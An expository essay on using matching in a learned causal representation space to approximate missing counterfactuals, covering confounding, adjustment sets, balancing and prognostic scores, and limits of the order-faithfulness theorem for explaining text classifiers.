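# Matching treated and control examples in a causal representation space to approximate counterfactuals

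## Missing counterfactuals, confounding and matching

Matching is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. A treatment is any variable whose effect someone wants to know, such as a drug, a school programme, or the quality of service in a restaurant review. For each example in the treatment group, an analyst finds the most similar example in the control group, which contains the examples with the other value of the treatment. The analyst uses this match in place of the counterfactual, which is what the treated example would have been had its treatment been different.

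Statisticians have worked on matching since the 1940s, mostly with people and a modest number of recorded characteristics. Newer work applies it to texts, medical records and single cells, where similarity is much harder to define. A common approach is to train a model that turns each example into a list of numbers, and to measure similarity between the lists. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) trained such a model for texts to explain language models' predictions by pairing each text with a comparable one.

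### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, illustrated the underlying problem with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. $Y_t$ is the child's score after the new programme, and $Y_c$ is the score the same child would have had after the standard one. Statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes, and the effect of the programme on this child is the difference $Y_t - Y_c$. We can observe only one of these scores because the child can't live through the same year twice, and a bigger sample or a better test doesn't change that. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

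Even when both potential outcomes seem obvious, one of them is assumed. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed off, but as Holland pointed out, that is an assumption. If the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening, the same observation would be weak evidence that the switch turned it on. Matching needs a similar but stronger assumption, because it compares two different children (or patients, or texts) rather than one room a second apart.

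An average effect is easier to estimate than an individual one. Over a population, it equals the average of $Y_t$ minus the average of $Y_c$, and the two averages can be estimated from different people. If a coin toss decides who gets the new programme, the two groups differ only by chance, even on characteristics nobody recorded, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect. If the effect varies from person to person, the average over everyone can differ from the average over the treatment group. Simple matching nearly always estimates the latter, because it starts from the treated examples and discards the controls that aren't matched to them.

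### Confounding, worked through with numbers

Without the coin toss, a plain comparison can mislead. Suppose a model scores restaurant reviews by starting at 2 points, adding 1 if the diner liked the food, and adding another 1 if the diner liked the service. Good service therefore raises the score by exactly 1. Now take 20 reviews, 10 describing good service and 10 describing bad service. The diner liked the food in 8 of the good-service reviews but in only 2 of the bad-service ones.

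| | Good food | Bad food | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 8 reviews, each scoring 4 | 2 reviews, each scoring 3 | 3.8 |
| Bad service | 2 reviews, each scoring 3 | 8 reviews, each scoring 2 | 2.2 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Comparing the two group averages gives a difference of 1.6. The extra 0.6 comes from food quality, because good food adds 1 point and is 60 percentage points more common in the good-service reviews. Comparing reviews with the same food quality removes this error and gives 1 in both columns.

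Statisticians call this distortion confounding, and a confounder is a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. "Controlling" or "adjusting" for a variable means what the table does: compare within each level of the variable, then average over the levels in proportion to how common they are. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook on machine learning, write it as

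$$P[Y=y \mid do(T:=t)] = \sum_x P[Y=y \mid T=t, X=x]\,P[X=x]$$

where $X$ is the variable to control for. The symbol *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks the difference between setting the treatment to $t$ and merely picking out the examples where it happens to be $t$. In the restaurant data half of all reviews have good food, so the average score with service set to good is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and with service set to bad it is 2.5.

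Explanations of real neural networks go wrong in the same way. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Its prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed only a bar's colour, so the true effect of colour was zero. They then applied TCAV, an explanation method that measures how sensitive a network's output is to movement in a concept's direction inside the network. TCAV gave colour an importance of 1.0. When colours were balanced across the two classes, it gave the correct answer of zero. The example is artificial, but it shows that the correlation in the pictures was enough to produce a false explanation of a network that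 ignored colour.

### Which variables to hold equal

Holding food equal was right in the restaurant example, but not every variable that correlates with the treatment should be held equal. To decide which ones should be, researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Three patterns in the graph matter for this choice.

In a fork, arrows run from one variable, the common cause, to two others. This creates a correlation between the two that is neither variable's effect on the other, and holding the common cause constant removes it. In a chain, arrows run from the treatment through a mediator to the outcome. Part of the treatment's effect passes through the mediator, so holding it constant removes that part from the estimate. In a collider, arrows run from two variables into a third. The third variable causes no bias unless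 it is held constant, which creates a new correlation between the other two.

Gat and colleagues illustrate the first two patterns with a medical case. A patient describes symptoms to an online doctor, and a classifier estimates which disease the patient has. One disease causes both cough and loss of taste, and a bad cough can also cause a sore throat. If the doctor wants to know how much the cough changed the classifier's estimate, loss of taste is a confounder and should stay fixed. Sore throat is a mediator. Fixing it gives the direct effect of the cough, while letting it change with the cough gives the total effect. Both effects are legitimate to estimate, and an analyst has to choose between them before looking for matches. For the total effect, the usual rule is never to match on anything the treatment may have affected, as Stuart (2010) states in the review *Matching Methods for Causal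 Inference*.

The restaurant data can show what a collider does. Suppose the diners also left star ratings that happen to follow the same formula as the model's scores. Food and service both influence the rating, so the rating is a collider. An analyst who matches reviews on their stars can use only the three-star reviews, because every four-star review has good service and every two-star review has bad service. Among the three-star reviews, those with good service all have bad food and those with bad service all have good food. The model gives all of them a 3, so the analyst wrongly concludes that service has no effect.

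An adjustment set is a set of variables that removes confounding when held equal. Pearl's back-door criterion is the standard way to find one from a causal graph. A set qualifies if it contains nothing that the treatment influences, directly or indirectly, and if it blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. For restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues use a graph in which an unrecorded state of the world influences food, service, ambiance and noise, and these four influence the text. Food doesn't cause good service in this graph, but both depend on the unrecorded state, which might include, perhaps, a competent manager. Every path from service back through that state to the text passes through food, ambiance or noise, so holding those three equal blocks the confounding without anyone having to measure the state itself.

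The criterion is safe but a little too strict. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) showed that some adjustment sets fail it and still give the right answer, and supplied a complete version. A more serious limitation is that the graph comes from someone's beliefs about the subject. If an arrow is missing, the adjustment set may be wrong even though the matches look just as good.

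### Effects on a model's predictions

When the outcome is a model's prediction, the two kinds of effect have their own names. Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect (CaCE), which is the average effect of a concept on the output of a classifier:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(T,t,t') = E[f(x') \mid do(T=t')] - E[f(x') \mid do(T=t)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $T$ is a concept, such as service, that changes from $t$ to $t'$. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, added the version for a single text, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). In the notation of Gat and colleagues it is

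$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_t,T,t') = E[f(x') \mid x_t, do(T=t')] - f(x_t)$$

The effect is how far the prediction moves when one concept in the text $x_t$ changes, along with whatever depends on that concept. It is an expectation because more than one text could result. Many classifiers output a probability for each class instead of one score, and for them the effect is a list of differences, one per class.

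A toy review from *CEBaB* reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Its counterfactual for good service keeps the lobster and decor the same but makes the waiter friendly. Once both texts exist, anyone with access to the model can compute the ICaCE by running the model on each and subtracting one output from the other.

In medicine, a doctor who wants to know what a drug did for a patient is missing an outcome that no one can go back and collect. A researcher studying a text classifier can score any text, but doesn't have the counterfactual text itself, such as the review the same diner would have written about the same evening if the waiter had been friendly. Goyal and colleagues made the same observation about images, where the step from image to prediction can be inspected and the hard part is producing the altered image.

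There are several ways to get the missing text. Abraham and colleagues paid people to write it. Gat and colleagues asked a large language model to write it, which works well but is slow, costs money for every text, and may require sending private data to an outside company. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses an explicit causal model of how each text is generated. Changing one concept in that model while holding its random inputs fixed yields a counterfactual text. Matching instead searches a candidate set of existing texts for one that has the friendly waiter and is otherwise as close as possible to the original.

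The match will be a different diner's review of a different meal, which adds more error to the estimate of an individual effect (ICaCE) than to the estimate of the average effect (CaCE). Differences in style or length unrelated to service tend to cancel over many pairs, so a CaCE estimate can still be accurate. An ICaCE estimate compares one text with its match, so anything peculiar about the match affects the result.

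### Exact, nearest-neighbour and Top-K matching

Exact matching, the simplest procedure, pairs two examples only if they agree on every covariate, meaning every recorded characteristic the analyst has decided to hold equal. In the restaurant data, the only covariate is food quality. If each bad-service review can be used only once, there are four pairs, two with good food and two with bad. Allowing reuse matches all ten good-service reviews and gives an estimate of exactly 1, but eight of the ten comparisons then use the same two bad-service reviews.

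Exact matching quickly becomes impractical as the number of covariates grows. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin with 671 people in the treatment group and 523 in the control group. Matching exactly on six categorical covariates left 23 pairs, so more than 96% of the treatment group had no match. With twenty yes-or-no covariates, there are over a million possible combinations, and most people share theirs with no one else. Discarding unmatched people can also cause bias, because those who remain may be unusual, and this bias can exceed what slightly imperfect matches would have caused. Yet Stuart also advises analysts to include many covariates, because leaving out an important confounder is the worse mistake, and some studies match on 50 or even 100. Exact matching can't handle that many without discarding most of the sample.

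Nearest-neighbour matching relaxes the requirement by pairing each treated example with the closest control, under a distance the analyst defines. A popular distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the covariates by how much they vary and allows for correlations among them. According to Stuart, it works quite well with fewer than about eight covariates and less well with many. The analyst can also set a caliper, a maximum distance for a match, but this can leave some treated examples unmatched. The analyst can instead match on the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates, which summarises all the covariates in one number.

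Top-K matching takes the K closest controls instead of one and averages over them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[f(m_i(x_t)) - f(x_t)\right]$$

where $m_i(x_t)$ is the $i$-th closest match. Averaging dampens the quirks of individual matches, and if those quirks are independent, ten matches cut their variance to a tenth. But each further match is by definition less similar than the one before. In the restaurant data, a review with good service and good food has only two bad-service reviews with good food to draw on. With K = 3 the third match must have bad food, the matches average 2.67 instead of 3, and the estimated benefit of good service rises from 1 to 1.33. The best K depends on how many good candidates there are.

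Stuart also insists that analysts choose matches without looking at the outcomes, so that they cannot steer the result. Similarly, if the matching for text classifiers does not use the model under study, analysts can use the same pairs to explain any number of models.

### Measuring similarity in a representation

Matching requires a sensible distance between examples, but a text has no obvious covariates from which to compute one. A representation supplies them as a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model computes from each example. Gat and colleagues compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

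An off-the-shelf representation reflects many properties, and most of them interfere with matching. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, food (1 if good, 0 if bad) and length in hundreds of words, and we match by straight-line distance. The review to explain has a rude waiter, good food and 100 words. One candidate has a friendly waiter, good food and 400 words, and another has a friendly waiter, bad food and 150 words. The longer candidate is at distance 3 and the shorter one at about 1.1, so the shorter one is chosen as the match, and under the earlier scoring rule the estimated effect of service is 3 − 3 = 0. If we divide the length coordinate by ten, the distances become 0.3 and 1.0, so the longer candidate is chosen and the estimate is 4 − 3 = 1, which is correct.

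A causal representation space is made by training a model to do this kind of rescaling, so that examples lie close together when they agree on the adjustment set. The argument for it also applies outside text. In *Matching on Balanced Nonlinear Representations for Treatment Effects Estimation* (2017), Li and Fu observed that existing methods matched either on all the original covariates, where the bias grows with their number, or on the propensity score alone, and that few used anything in between. They proposed learning a space of a few dimensions and matching there. Whether a learned space keeps the confounders and drops only the noise has to be tested empirically, because the distance between two examples doesn't show it.

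Matches are hard to check because the counterfactuals they are meant to approximate are missing by definition. Researchers have worked around this in five ways. Theoretical results give conditions that guarantee that matching succeeds, but they don't establish whether a given dataset meets those conditions. For texts, researchers can compare matches directly with reference counterfactuals, which people edit by hand or a known causal model generates. For patients, researchers can combine real characteristics with simulated outcomes. A formula produces both potential outcomes, so the true effect is known, but it is only as realistic as the formula. In laboratory experiments on cells, researchers control the treatment but still can't observe the same cell both treated and untreated. Studies of real records are closest to the intended use but are the hardest to check, except in the few cases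 where researchers have also studied the same question in a randomized trial.

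## When a matched example can stand in for a counterfactual

Using a match in place of the missing counterfactual requires several assumptions, and data alone can confirm few of them. Here, $T$ is 1 for treated examples and 0 for controls, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are an example's outcomes with and without the treatment, and $X$ is the variables in the adjustment set.

### Assumptions about the data

Consistency means that an example's recorded outcome is its potential outcome under the treatment it received, so if $T_i = t$, then $Y_i = Y_i(t)$. This fails when one label covers several treatments. Suppose some schools taught the new arithmetic programme with trained staff and others only handed out the workbook. Each child then has two possible scores after the programme. Concept labels on texts are prone to this problem, because "good service" may mean a friendly waiter or a fast kitchen, and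 a classifier may respond differently to each.

No interference means that $Y_i(t)$ stays the same whatever treatment the other examples receive. Vaccines break this assumption. An unvaccinated person in a mostly vaccinated town is unlikely to catch the disease, so comparing a vaccinated person with them understates the vaccine's effect. A classifier that scores each text separately satisfies the assumption automatically, but a language model that rates twenty reviews in a single prompt may not. No interference and the assumption that a treatment has no hidden versions are usually called, together, the stable unit treatment value assumption, as in *Propensity Score Matching* (Wan, 2024).

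The third assumption is that no confounder is missing from the adjustment set:

$$\{Y(0), Y(1)\} \perp T \mid X$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among examples with the same $X$, the treatment and control groups must have the same distribution of potential outcomes. If surgeons avoid operating on frail patients and the records don't mention frailty, the matched controls will be frailer than the patients who had surgery, and the operation will look better than it is. The recorded data can't rule this out, but a sensitivity analysis can be used to calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

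Overlap requires $0 < P(T=1 \mid X=x) < 1$ for every $x$ that occurs. A hospital that gives a drug to everyone over 80 violates it, because no untreated patients of that age exist. In *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, King and Nielsen (2019) treat overlap as a condition for the counterfactual question to make sense, because a treated patient has an untreated outcome only if that patient could conceivably have gone untreated. Estimating effects on the treatment group requires only $P(T=1 \mid X=x) < 1$. A matching program gives no warning when overlap fails, because it can always find a nearest candidate.

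Exact agreement on $X$ is rare, so matching also needs outcomes to vary smoothly with distance. One way to write this is

$$|\mu_0(x) - \mu_0(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

where $\mu_0(x)$ is the average untreated outcome of examples with covariates $x$, $d$ is the distance, and $L$ is a constant. If $L$ is 2, a match at distance 0.1 can be wrong by at most 0.2 on average. King and Nielsen place the same limit on the models that analysts fit to outcomes. Text classifiers can easily violate it, since the word "not" may reverse a prediction while hardly moving the text in an off-the-shelf representation.

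Smoothness helps only if close candidates exist. For controls spread evenly over a cube with three covariates, King and Nielsen give the expected distance to the nearest control as $0.554\,n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of controls. That distance is about 0.12 for 100 controls, and halving it requires 800 controls in total. With $k$ covariates, halving the distance requires $2^k$ times as many controls, or about a million times as many when $k$ is 20. This is the main reason to match in a space with fewer dimensions.

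### What a learned space must keep

Matching in a learned space adds a condition. If $\phi(X)$ is the representation, we need

$$\{Y(0), Y(1)\} \perp T \mid \phi(X)$$

and this does not follow from the same statement about $X$. Take the restaurant data again, where good service raises the score by exactly 1, and suppose the representation records only the length of each review. If length has nothing to do with food, the nearest bad-service review is in effect a random one. The matches then average 2.2 against 3.8 for the good-service reviews, and the estimate is 1.6, the same wrong answer as with no matching at all. The distances between matched reviews could still be tiny.

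Estimating individual effects requires the representation to keep even more information. Gat and colleagues point out that style, syntax and length affect a review's text without being confounders, so an estimate of the average effect (CaCE) is valid without holding them equal, though holding them equal makes it more precise. An estimate of the individual effect (ICaCE) can be wrong if they differ. In the earlier example, differences in length didn't matter because the scoring rule ignored length. But if a model has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, matching a short review to a long one adds the effect of length to the estimate.

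### Balancing scores

How much of $X$ can a representation throw away? The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin answered this for average effects in 1983. They defined a balancing score as any function $b(X)$ for which

$$X \perp T \mid b(X)$$

so that among examples with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. Writing $e(X) = P(T=1 \mid X)$ for the propensity score, they proved that $b(X)$ is a balancing score if and only if it determines $e(X)$, meaning that $e(X) = f(b(X))$ for some function $f$. They also proved that if $X$ is enough to remove confounding, any balancing score is enough too.

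The argument is short. If $b$ determines $e$, all examples with the same $b$ have the same chance of treatment, so knowing the rest of their covariates doesn't help to predict who was treated. In the other direction, suppose $b$ does not determine $e$. Then some value of $b$ covers two kinds of example with different chances of treatment, say 0.2 and 0.7. The second kind will be more common in the treatment group than in the control group, so $b$ fails to balance them. For the claim about confounding, write

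$$P(T=1 \mid Y(0),Y(1),b(X)) = E[\,e(X) \mid Y(0),Y(1),b(X)\,] = e(X)$$

The first equality averages over the examples that share a value of $b$ and uses the assumption that $X$ removes confounding. The second holds because $b$ determines $e$. The result does not depend on the potential outcomes, so the treatment is independent of them given $b$.

The covariates themselves are the finest balancing score, and the propensity score $e(X)$ is the coarsest. To find scores in between, Clivio, Falck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Score Matching for High-Dimensional Causal Inference*, train a neural network to predict the treatment from the covariates. If the network's output equals the true propensity score, every hidden layer is a balancing score, because the later layers compute $e(X)$ from it. An analyst can then match on a hidden layer with, say, five dimensions.

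Clivio and colleagues admit that real networks mostly fail to meet this condition. For that case, they prove that the imbalance in the covariates is at most the imbalance in the representation plus a term for how much the covariates still differ between the groups among examples with the same representation. Computing that extra term doesn't require the true propensity score, but the term is hard to estimate because few examples share any given value of the representation.

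A representation that preserves every variable in the adjustment set passes Rosenbaum and Rubin's test automatically, since those variables determine the propensity score.

### Equal propensity and unlike examples

Balance is a property of groups, and two examples with the same propensity score can be very different. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to half of its 80-year-olds with normal blood pressure and to half of its 50-year-olds with very high blood pressure, so every patient has a propensity score of 0.5. Without the drug, the older patients stay 30 days and the younger ones stay 10. The drug shortens every stay by 5 days.

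Matching on the propensity score may pair a treated older patient (25 days) with an untreated younger one (10 days), which suggests that the drug added 15 days. It may also pair a treated younger patient (5 days) with an untreated older one (30 days), which suggests that the drug saved 25. The two estimates average to a saving of 5 days, which is correct, but each estimate is wrong by 20 days.

The statistician Ben Hansen proposed a different summary in 2008, the prognostic score. It is a function $\psi(X)$ that captures everything in the covariates that helps to predict the untreated outcome:

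$$Y(0) \perp X \mid \psi(X)$$

In the hospital example, the prognostic score $\psi(X)$ could be the expected stay without the drug, which is 30 days for one kind of patient and 10 for the other. A match with the same prognostic score has the same expected stay without the drug as the treated patient, so both individual estimates are a reduction of 5 days. Matching on the prognostic score also removes confounding from the estimated average effect on the treatment group, provided $X$ contains all the confounders. The treatment is then related to the untreated outcome only through $X$, and $X$ gives no further information about that outcome once $\psi(X)$ is known.

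The prognostic score is therefore closer to what we want for individual counterfactuals. But an analyst has to look at outcomes to estimate it, and Stuart's rule is to choose matches without looking at outcomes. Fitting the score on controls that won't be used as matches reduces the risk that outcomes influence the choice. Explaining text classifiers also raises a second problem. The outcome is the model's prediction, so each model has its own prognostic score, and the same pairs could no longer be used for every model.

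### King and Nielsen's criticism of propensity matching

King and Nielsen think analysts should stop matching on propensity scores. Their argument starts from two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomized experiment, a coin toss decides each person's treatment, which leaves chance differences between the groups. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher first pairs people who are alike and then tosses a coin within each pair, which leaves no imbalance in the recorded covariates. Exact matching approximates the fully blocked experiment, while propensity score matching can only approximate the completely randomized one.

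This reduces precision. King and Nielsen's more surprising claim is that propensity matching can also make the treated and control groups less alike. Analysts often tighten the caliper to discard the pairs whose scores differ most. Once the remaining pairs have nearly equal scores, discarding more of them is random with respect to everything else about the examples, which tends to increase the imbalance between the groups. For example, if each group contains one man and one woman, the groups are perfectly balanced. Removing one person at random from each group leaves a man matched with a woman half the time. King and Nielsen call this the propensity score matching paradox.

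King and Nielsen demonstrated this on 100 simulated datasets, each with 100 treated examples, 100 controls, two covariates and a true effect of 2. At each stage of discarding, they fitted 512 regression models with different covariate terms and recorded the spread of the estimates and the largest estimate. Both measures improved at first under propensity matching and then got much worse, while under Mahalanobis matching they kept improving. King and Nielsen also reanalysed a survey of 3,141 Kenyans about civic education and a study of cuts in foreign aid. In both, tightening the caliper immediately increased imbalance. They found similar patterns in almost all of the more than 20 unpublished datasets that other researchers shared with them.

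Wan disputes how King and Nielsen measured both imbalance and bias. They measured imbalance as a distance, which is never negative, so mismatches in opposite directions add up when they should cancel. Wan simulated 5,000 datasets of 1,500 people with five confounders and gradually tightened the caliper. Once the caliper was tighter than 0.2 standard deviations of the log-odds of treatment, the Mahalanobis distance between the group averages rose again, much as King and Nielsen had found. But the signed difference in the one confounder that Wan tracked stayed near zero, and a simple comparison of outcomes stayed nearly unbiased. Wan attributes the rising distance to the shrinking sample and sees no reason to keep tightening once the groups are balanced. To measure bias, King and Nielsen picked the largest of 512 estimates, which would bias the result of even a perfect randomized experiment.

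*On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) deals with matching that uses each control only once, which goes wrong where treated examples outnumber the suitable controls. Another objection to matching on the raw covariates, as King and Nielsen recommend, is that it would make this problem worse, since the propensity score is the coarsest balancing score.

I think Wan is right about bias in average effects, as in the hospital example, where the two errors of 20 days cancel. King and Nielsen have a point about any single dataset, where chance imbalance is real and grows as the sample shrinks. Their measure is also more relevant to individual counterfactuals, because averaging can't remove the mismatch in a single pair, so the distance within the pair matters whatever its direction. But their advice to match on the covariates themselves doesn't help much with text, and they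 concede that no matching method works very well in high enough dimensions.

### The order-faithfulness theorem

Gat and colleagues ask for something weaker than an accurate effect. They call an explanation method $S$ order-faithful if it ranks concepts correctly on average:

$$E[S(f,C_1)] > E[S(f,C_2)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are changes to two concepts, such as service and food each going from bad to good, and the expectation is over datasets. The method may misestimate every effect as long as it ranks them correctly. The ranking uses signed effects, so a change that lowers the score by 0.8 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1.

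The theorem compares two classes of method. The first uses approximated counterfactuals, which Gat and colleagues define as texts $\tilde{x}_{t'}$ satisfying

$$f(\tilde{x}_{t'}) = f(x_{T=t'}) + \epsilon, \qquad E[\epsilon] = 0$$

where $x_{T=t'}$ is the true counterfactual. The second class, "non-causal" methods, contains every method that computes its answer only from the observed texts, the model's predictions and the treatment labels. The difference between two group averages is an example. The theorem states that methods of the first class are always order-faithful. For any non-causal method and any process that generates texts, there is a slightly modified process and a model for which the method fails.

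The first half holds because the errors average zero. Each expected estimate therefore equals the corresponding CaCE, so the expected estimates have the same order as the CaCEs.

The second half uses a hidden confounder, illustrated here with restaurant reviews. Suppose model $f$ adds 0.5 to the score for good service and 0.4 for good food. Suppose also that every expensive restaurant has good service and every cheap one has bad service, but nobody recorded which restaurants are expensive. A second model, $f'$, adds 0.3 for good service, 0.4 for good food, and 0.2 if the restaurant is expensive. The two models give the same score on every existing review, so a non-causal method has to rank service and food the same way for both. But service matters more than food in $f$ (0.5 against 0.4) and less than food in $f'$ (0.3 against 0.4), so its ranking is wrong for one of the models.

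(The published proof contains a sign error. As printed, its modified model would raise the effect of service to 0.7 in this example, which reverses nothing. Swapping the signs of the two added terms repairs it.)

### Do real matches satisfy the definition?

The first half of the theorem depends on the condition $E[\epsilon]=0$, which is part of the definition. Gat and colleagues don't derive this condition for matching or for texts that a language model writes. For a matching method to meet it, the assumptions at the start of this section must hold.

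Suppose the true effects are 0.5 for service and 0.4 for food, but matching estimates them as 0.4 for service and 0.5 for food.

| | True effect | Bias | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Food | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

The order is now reversed, although neither bias looks alarming. In general, the ranking is correct if the weaker concept's bias exceeds the stronger one's by less than the gap between their true effects. Equal biases of any size preserve the order, so a method that overestimated every effect by 0.3 would still be order-faithful. Zero-mean errors are therefore sufficient but not necessary. I wouldn't count on equal biases, though, because each concept has its own confounders and supply of good matches.

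Matching is likely to leave some bias even with the right adjustment set. Suppose food quality varies continuously and good-service reviews tend to describe better food. The closest bad-service review to one that praises the food highly will then usually describe slightly worse food. These mismatches bias the estimate in the same direction as the original confounding. They shrink as the candidate set grows, but slowly if the space has many dimensions.

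A real matcher would fail under the hidden confounder in the proof. For a bad-service review of a cheap restaurant and model $f'$, the true counterfactual is a good-service review of a cheap restaurant, but no such review exists. Every candidate with good service comes from an expensive restaurant, so the estimated effect of service is 0.5, when the true effect is 0.3. The error is +0.2 on average, and the matcher ranks service above food, just as the non-causal methods do. Like those methods, it works from observed texts, labels and predictions, which are all the same for $f$ and $f'$. The theorem therefore supports methods that have good counterfactuals over methods that don't, but it doesn't establish that matching provides good counterfactuals.

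Editing the text is more likely to work here. If a writer changes only the waiter's behaviour and leaves every sign of a cheap restaurant in place, $f'$ correctly raises the score by 0.3. This depends on the writer not changing a concept that nobody mentioned. A language model asked for better service might well add linen tablecloths, which suggest a more expensive restaurant.

The proof uses an extreme case in which the confounder completely determines the treatment. If one cheap restaurant in ten had good service instead, suitable matches would exist, but the matcher would still have to find them. A general-purpose representation might place reviews of cheap restaurants near each other without being trained to. A representation trained to keep only the confounders listed in a causal graph could discard information about price if the graph doesn't include it. Training a representation around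 a causal graph could therefore lead to worse matches when the graph is incomplete.

### What averaging over K matches can fix

Gat and colleagues use the error term $\epsilon$ to explain why Top-K matching helps: averaging over several approximated counterfactuals reduces the variance of the error. This is true, but under their definition variance is the only problem there is. For real matches we should split the error into a bias $\beta$, the part that is there on average, and noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is independent across matches, the expected squared error of the average is

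$$\beta_K^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

where $\beta_K$ is the average bias of the K closest matches. The second term shrinks as K grows. The first doesn't, and it usually grows as the matches become less similar.

The table gives the typical error (the square root of this formula) for made-up values. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the closest match has a bias of 0.1. In the last column $\beta_K$ rises by 0.005 with each additional match.

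| K | Bias stays at 0.1 | Bias grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Gat and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the last column when they used their matching method to explain DistilBERT, a small language model. The error fell until K was around 20 and then rose, but it was not as high as with a single match until K passed 100. They used K = 10 in their main experiments and describe that choice as arbitrary.

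Averaging also helps less when the errors are correlated, as they often will be. For example, all ten matches for an unusually long review are likely to be shorter than the review, so they share any error caused by the difference in length. If the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, averaging $K$ matches leaves a fraction $(1 + (K-1)\rho)/K$ of the variance. With $\rho = 0.3$ and ten matches, that is 37%, compared with 10% for independent errors.

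Averaging does not correct the reversed ranking of service and food. If the biases stay at −0.1 and +0.1, adding matches and texts only brings the two estimates closer to 0.4 and 0.5, which makes the wrong order more certain. Averaging doesn't remove the hidden confounder either, because all K matches for a cheap restaurant's review come from expensive restaurants.

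## Why strong confounding leaves few good matches

In the proof of the order-faithfulness theorem, the confounder completely determines the treatment, so no suitable matches exist. Real confounders are rarely that strong, but the better a confounder predicts the treatment, the fewer controls resemble the treated examples, and the less matching reduces the original bias.

### One confounder and 1,000 controls

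Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients, and each patient has a severity score $X$. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for untreated patients and mean $m$ for treated patients. Without the drug, a patient would stay in hospital $bX$ days longer than the average untreated patient. The analyst has 1,000 untreated patients as controls and matches each treated patient to the control with the closest score, using the same control more than once if needed.

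Without matching, the comparison is biased by $bm$, because the treated patients would have stayed $bm$ days longer on average even without the drug. Matching replaces the missing outcome of patient $i$, which is $bX_i$, with the outcome of the match $j(i)$, which is $bX_{j(i)}$. The remaining bias is therefore

$$b \cdot E[X_i - X_{j(i)}]$$

or $b$ times the average gap within pairs.

The highest of 1,000 control scores is about 3.24 on average. A treated patient with a score of 5 usually gets that control as a match, which leaves a gap of about 1.76. Gaps also tend to be positive for patients inside the controls' range. Controls become rarer as severity rises, so the nearest one is more likely to be less sick than the treated patient than to be sicker. If $R$ is the distance to the nearest control, the expected gap for a patient with score $x$ works out as

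$$E[X_i - X_{j(i)} \mid X_i = x] = E[R \tanh(xR)]$$

With 1,000 controls, this is 0.0003 at a score of 2, 0.05 at 3 and 0.76 at 4. Averaging it over the treated patients gives the remaining bias in the table. The second column shows how accurately severity alone can predict who received the drug when the two groups are equally large.

| $m$ | Best accuracy in predicting treatment | Treated patients above 3.24 | Bias without matching | Bias after matching | Share of bias left |
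|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1% | $b$ | $0.007b$ | 0.7% |
| 2 | 84% | 11% | $2b$ | $0.06b$ | 3% |
| 3 | 93% | 40% | $3b$ | $0.31b$ | 10% |
| 4 | 98% | 78% | $4b$ | $0.91b$ | 23% |

Matching removes most of the bias in every row, but tripling $m$ from 1 to 3 makes the remaining bias more than forty times as large. Whether $0.31b$ matters depends on the size of the true effect. If each point of severity adds 10 days and the drug saves 3 days, the remaining bias at $m = 3$ is 3.1 days in the other direction, so the drug appears to have no benefit.

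Collecting more controls improves matching slowly, because the maximum of a normal sample grows slowly with sample size. With a million controls, the highest control score is about 4.86 on average, and 3% of the treated patients at $m = 3$ still score above it.

Strong confounding also makes the estimate noisier. At $m = 3$, the 40% of treated patients above the highest control are all matched to that control, so anything unusual about that person affects 40% of the comparisons. Top-K matching reduces this noise by averaging over K controls, but adds bias. The ten sickest controls have an average score of about 2.6, so for a treated patient with a score of 4, using ten matches instead of one raises the gap between the patient's score and the matches' average from about 0.8 to 1.4.

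### How fast the bias shrinks with more data

Abadie and Imbens (2006), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what happens to matching as samples grow while the number of matches per example stays fixed. They assume that the covariates are continuous, that they lie in a bounded region where no part is nearly empty, and that the chance of treatment stays away from 0 and 1. If outcomes also vary smoothly, the bias in a given sample of size $N$ shrinks at least as fast as

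$$N^{-1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of continuous covariates. Sampling noise shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$.

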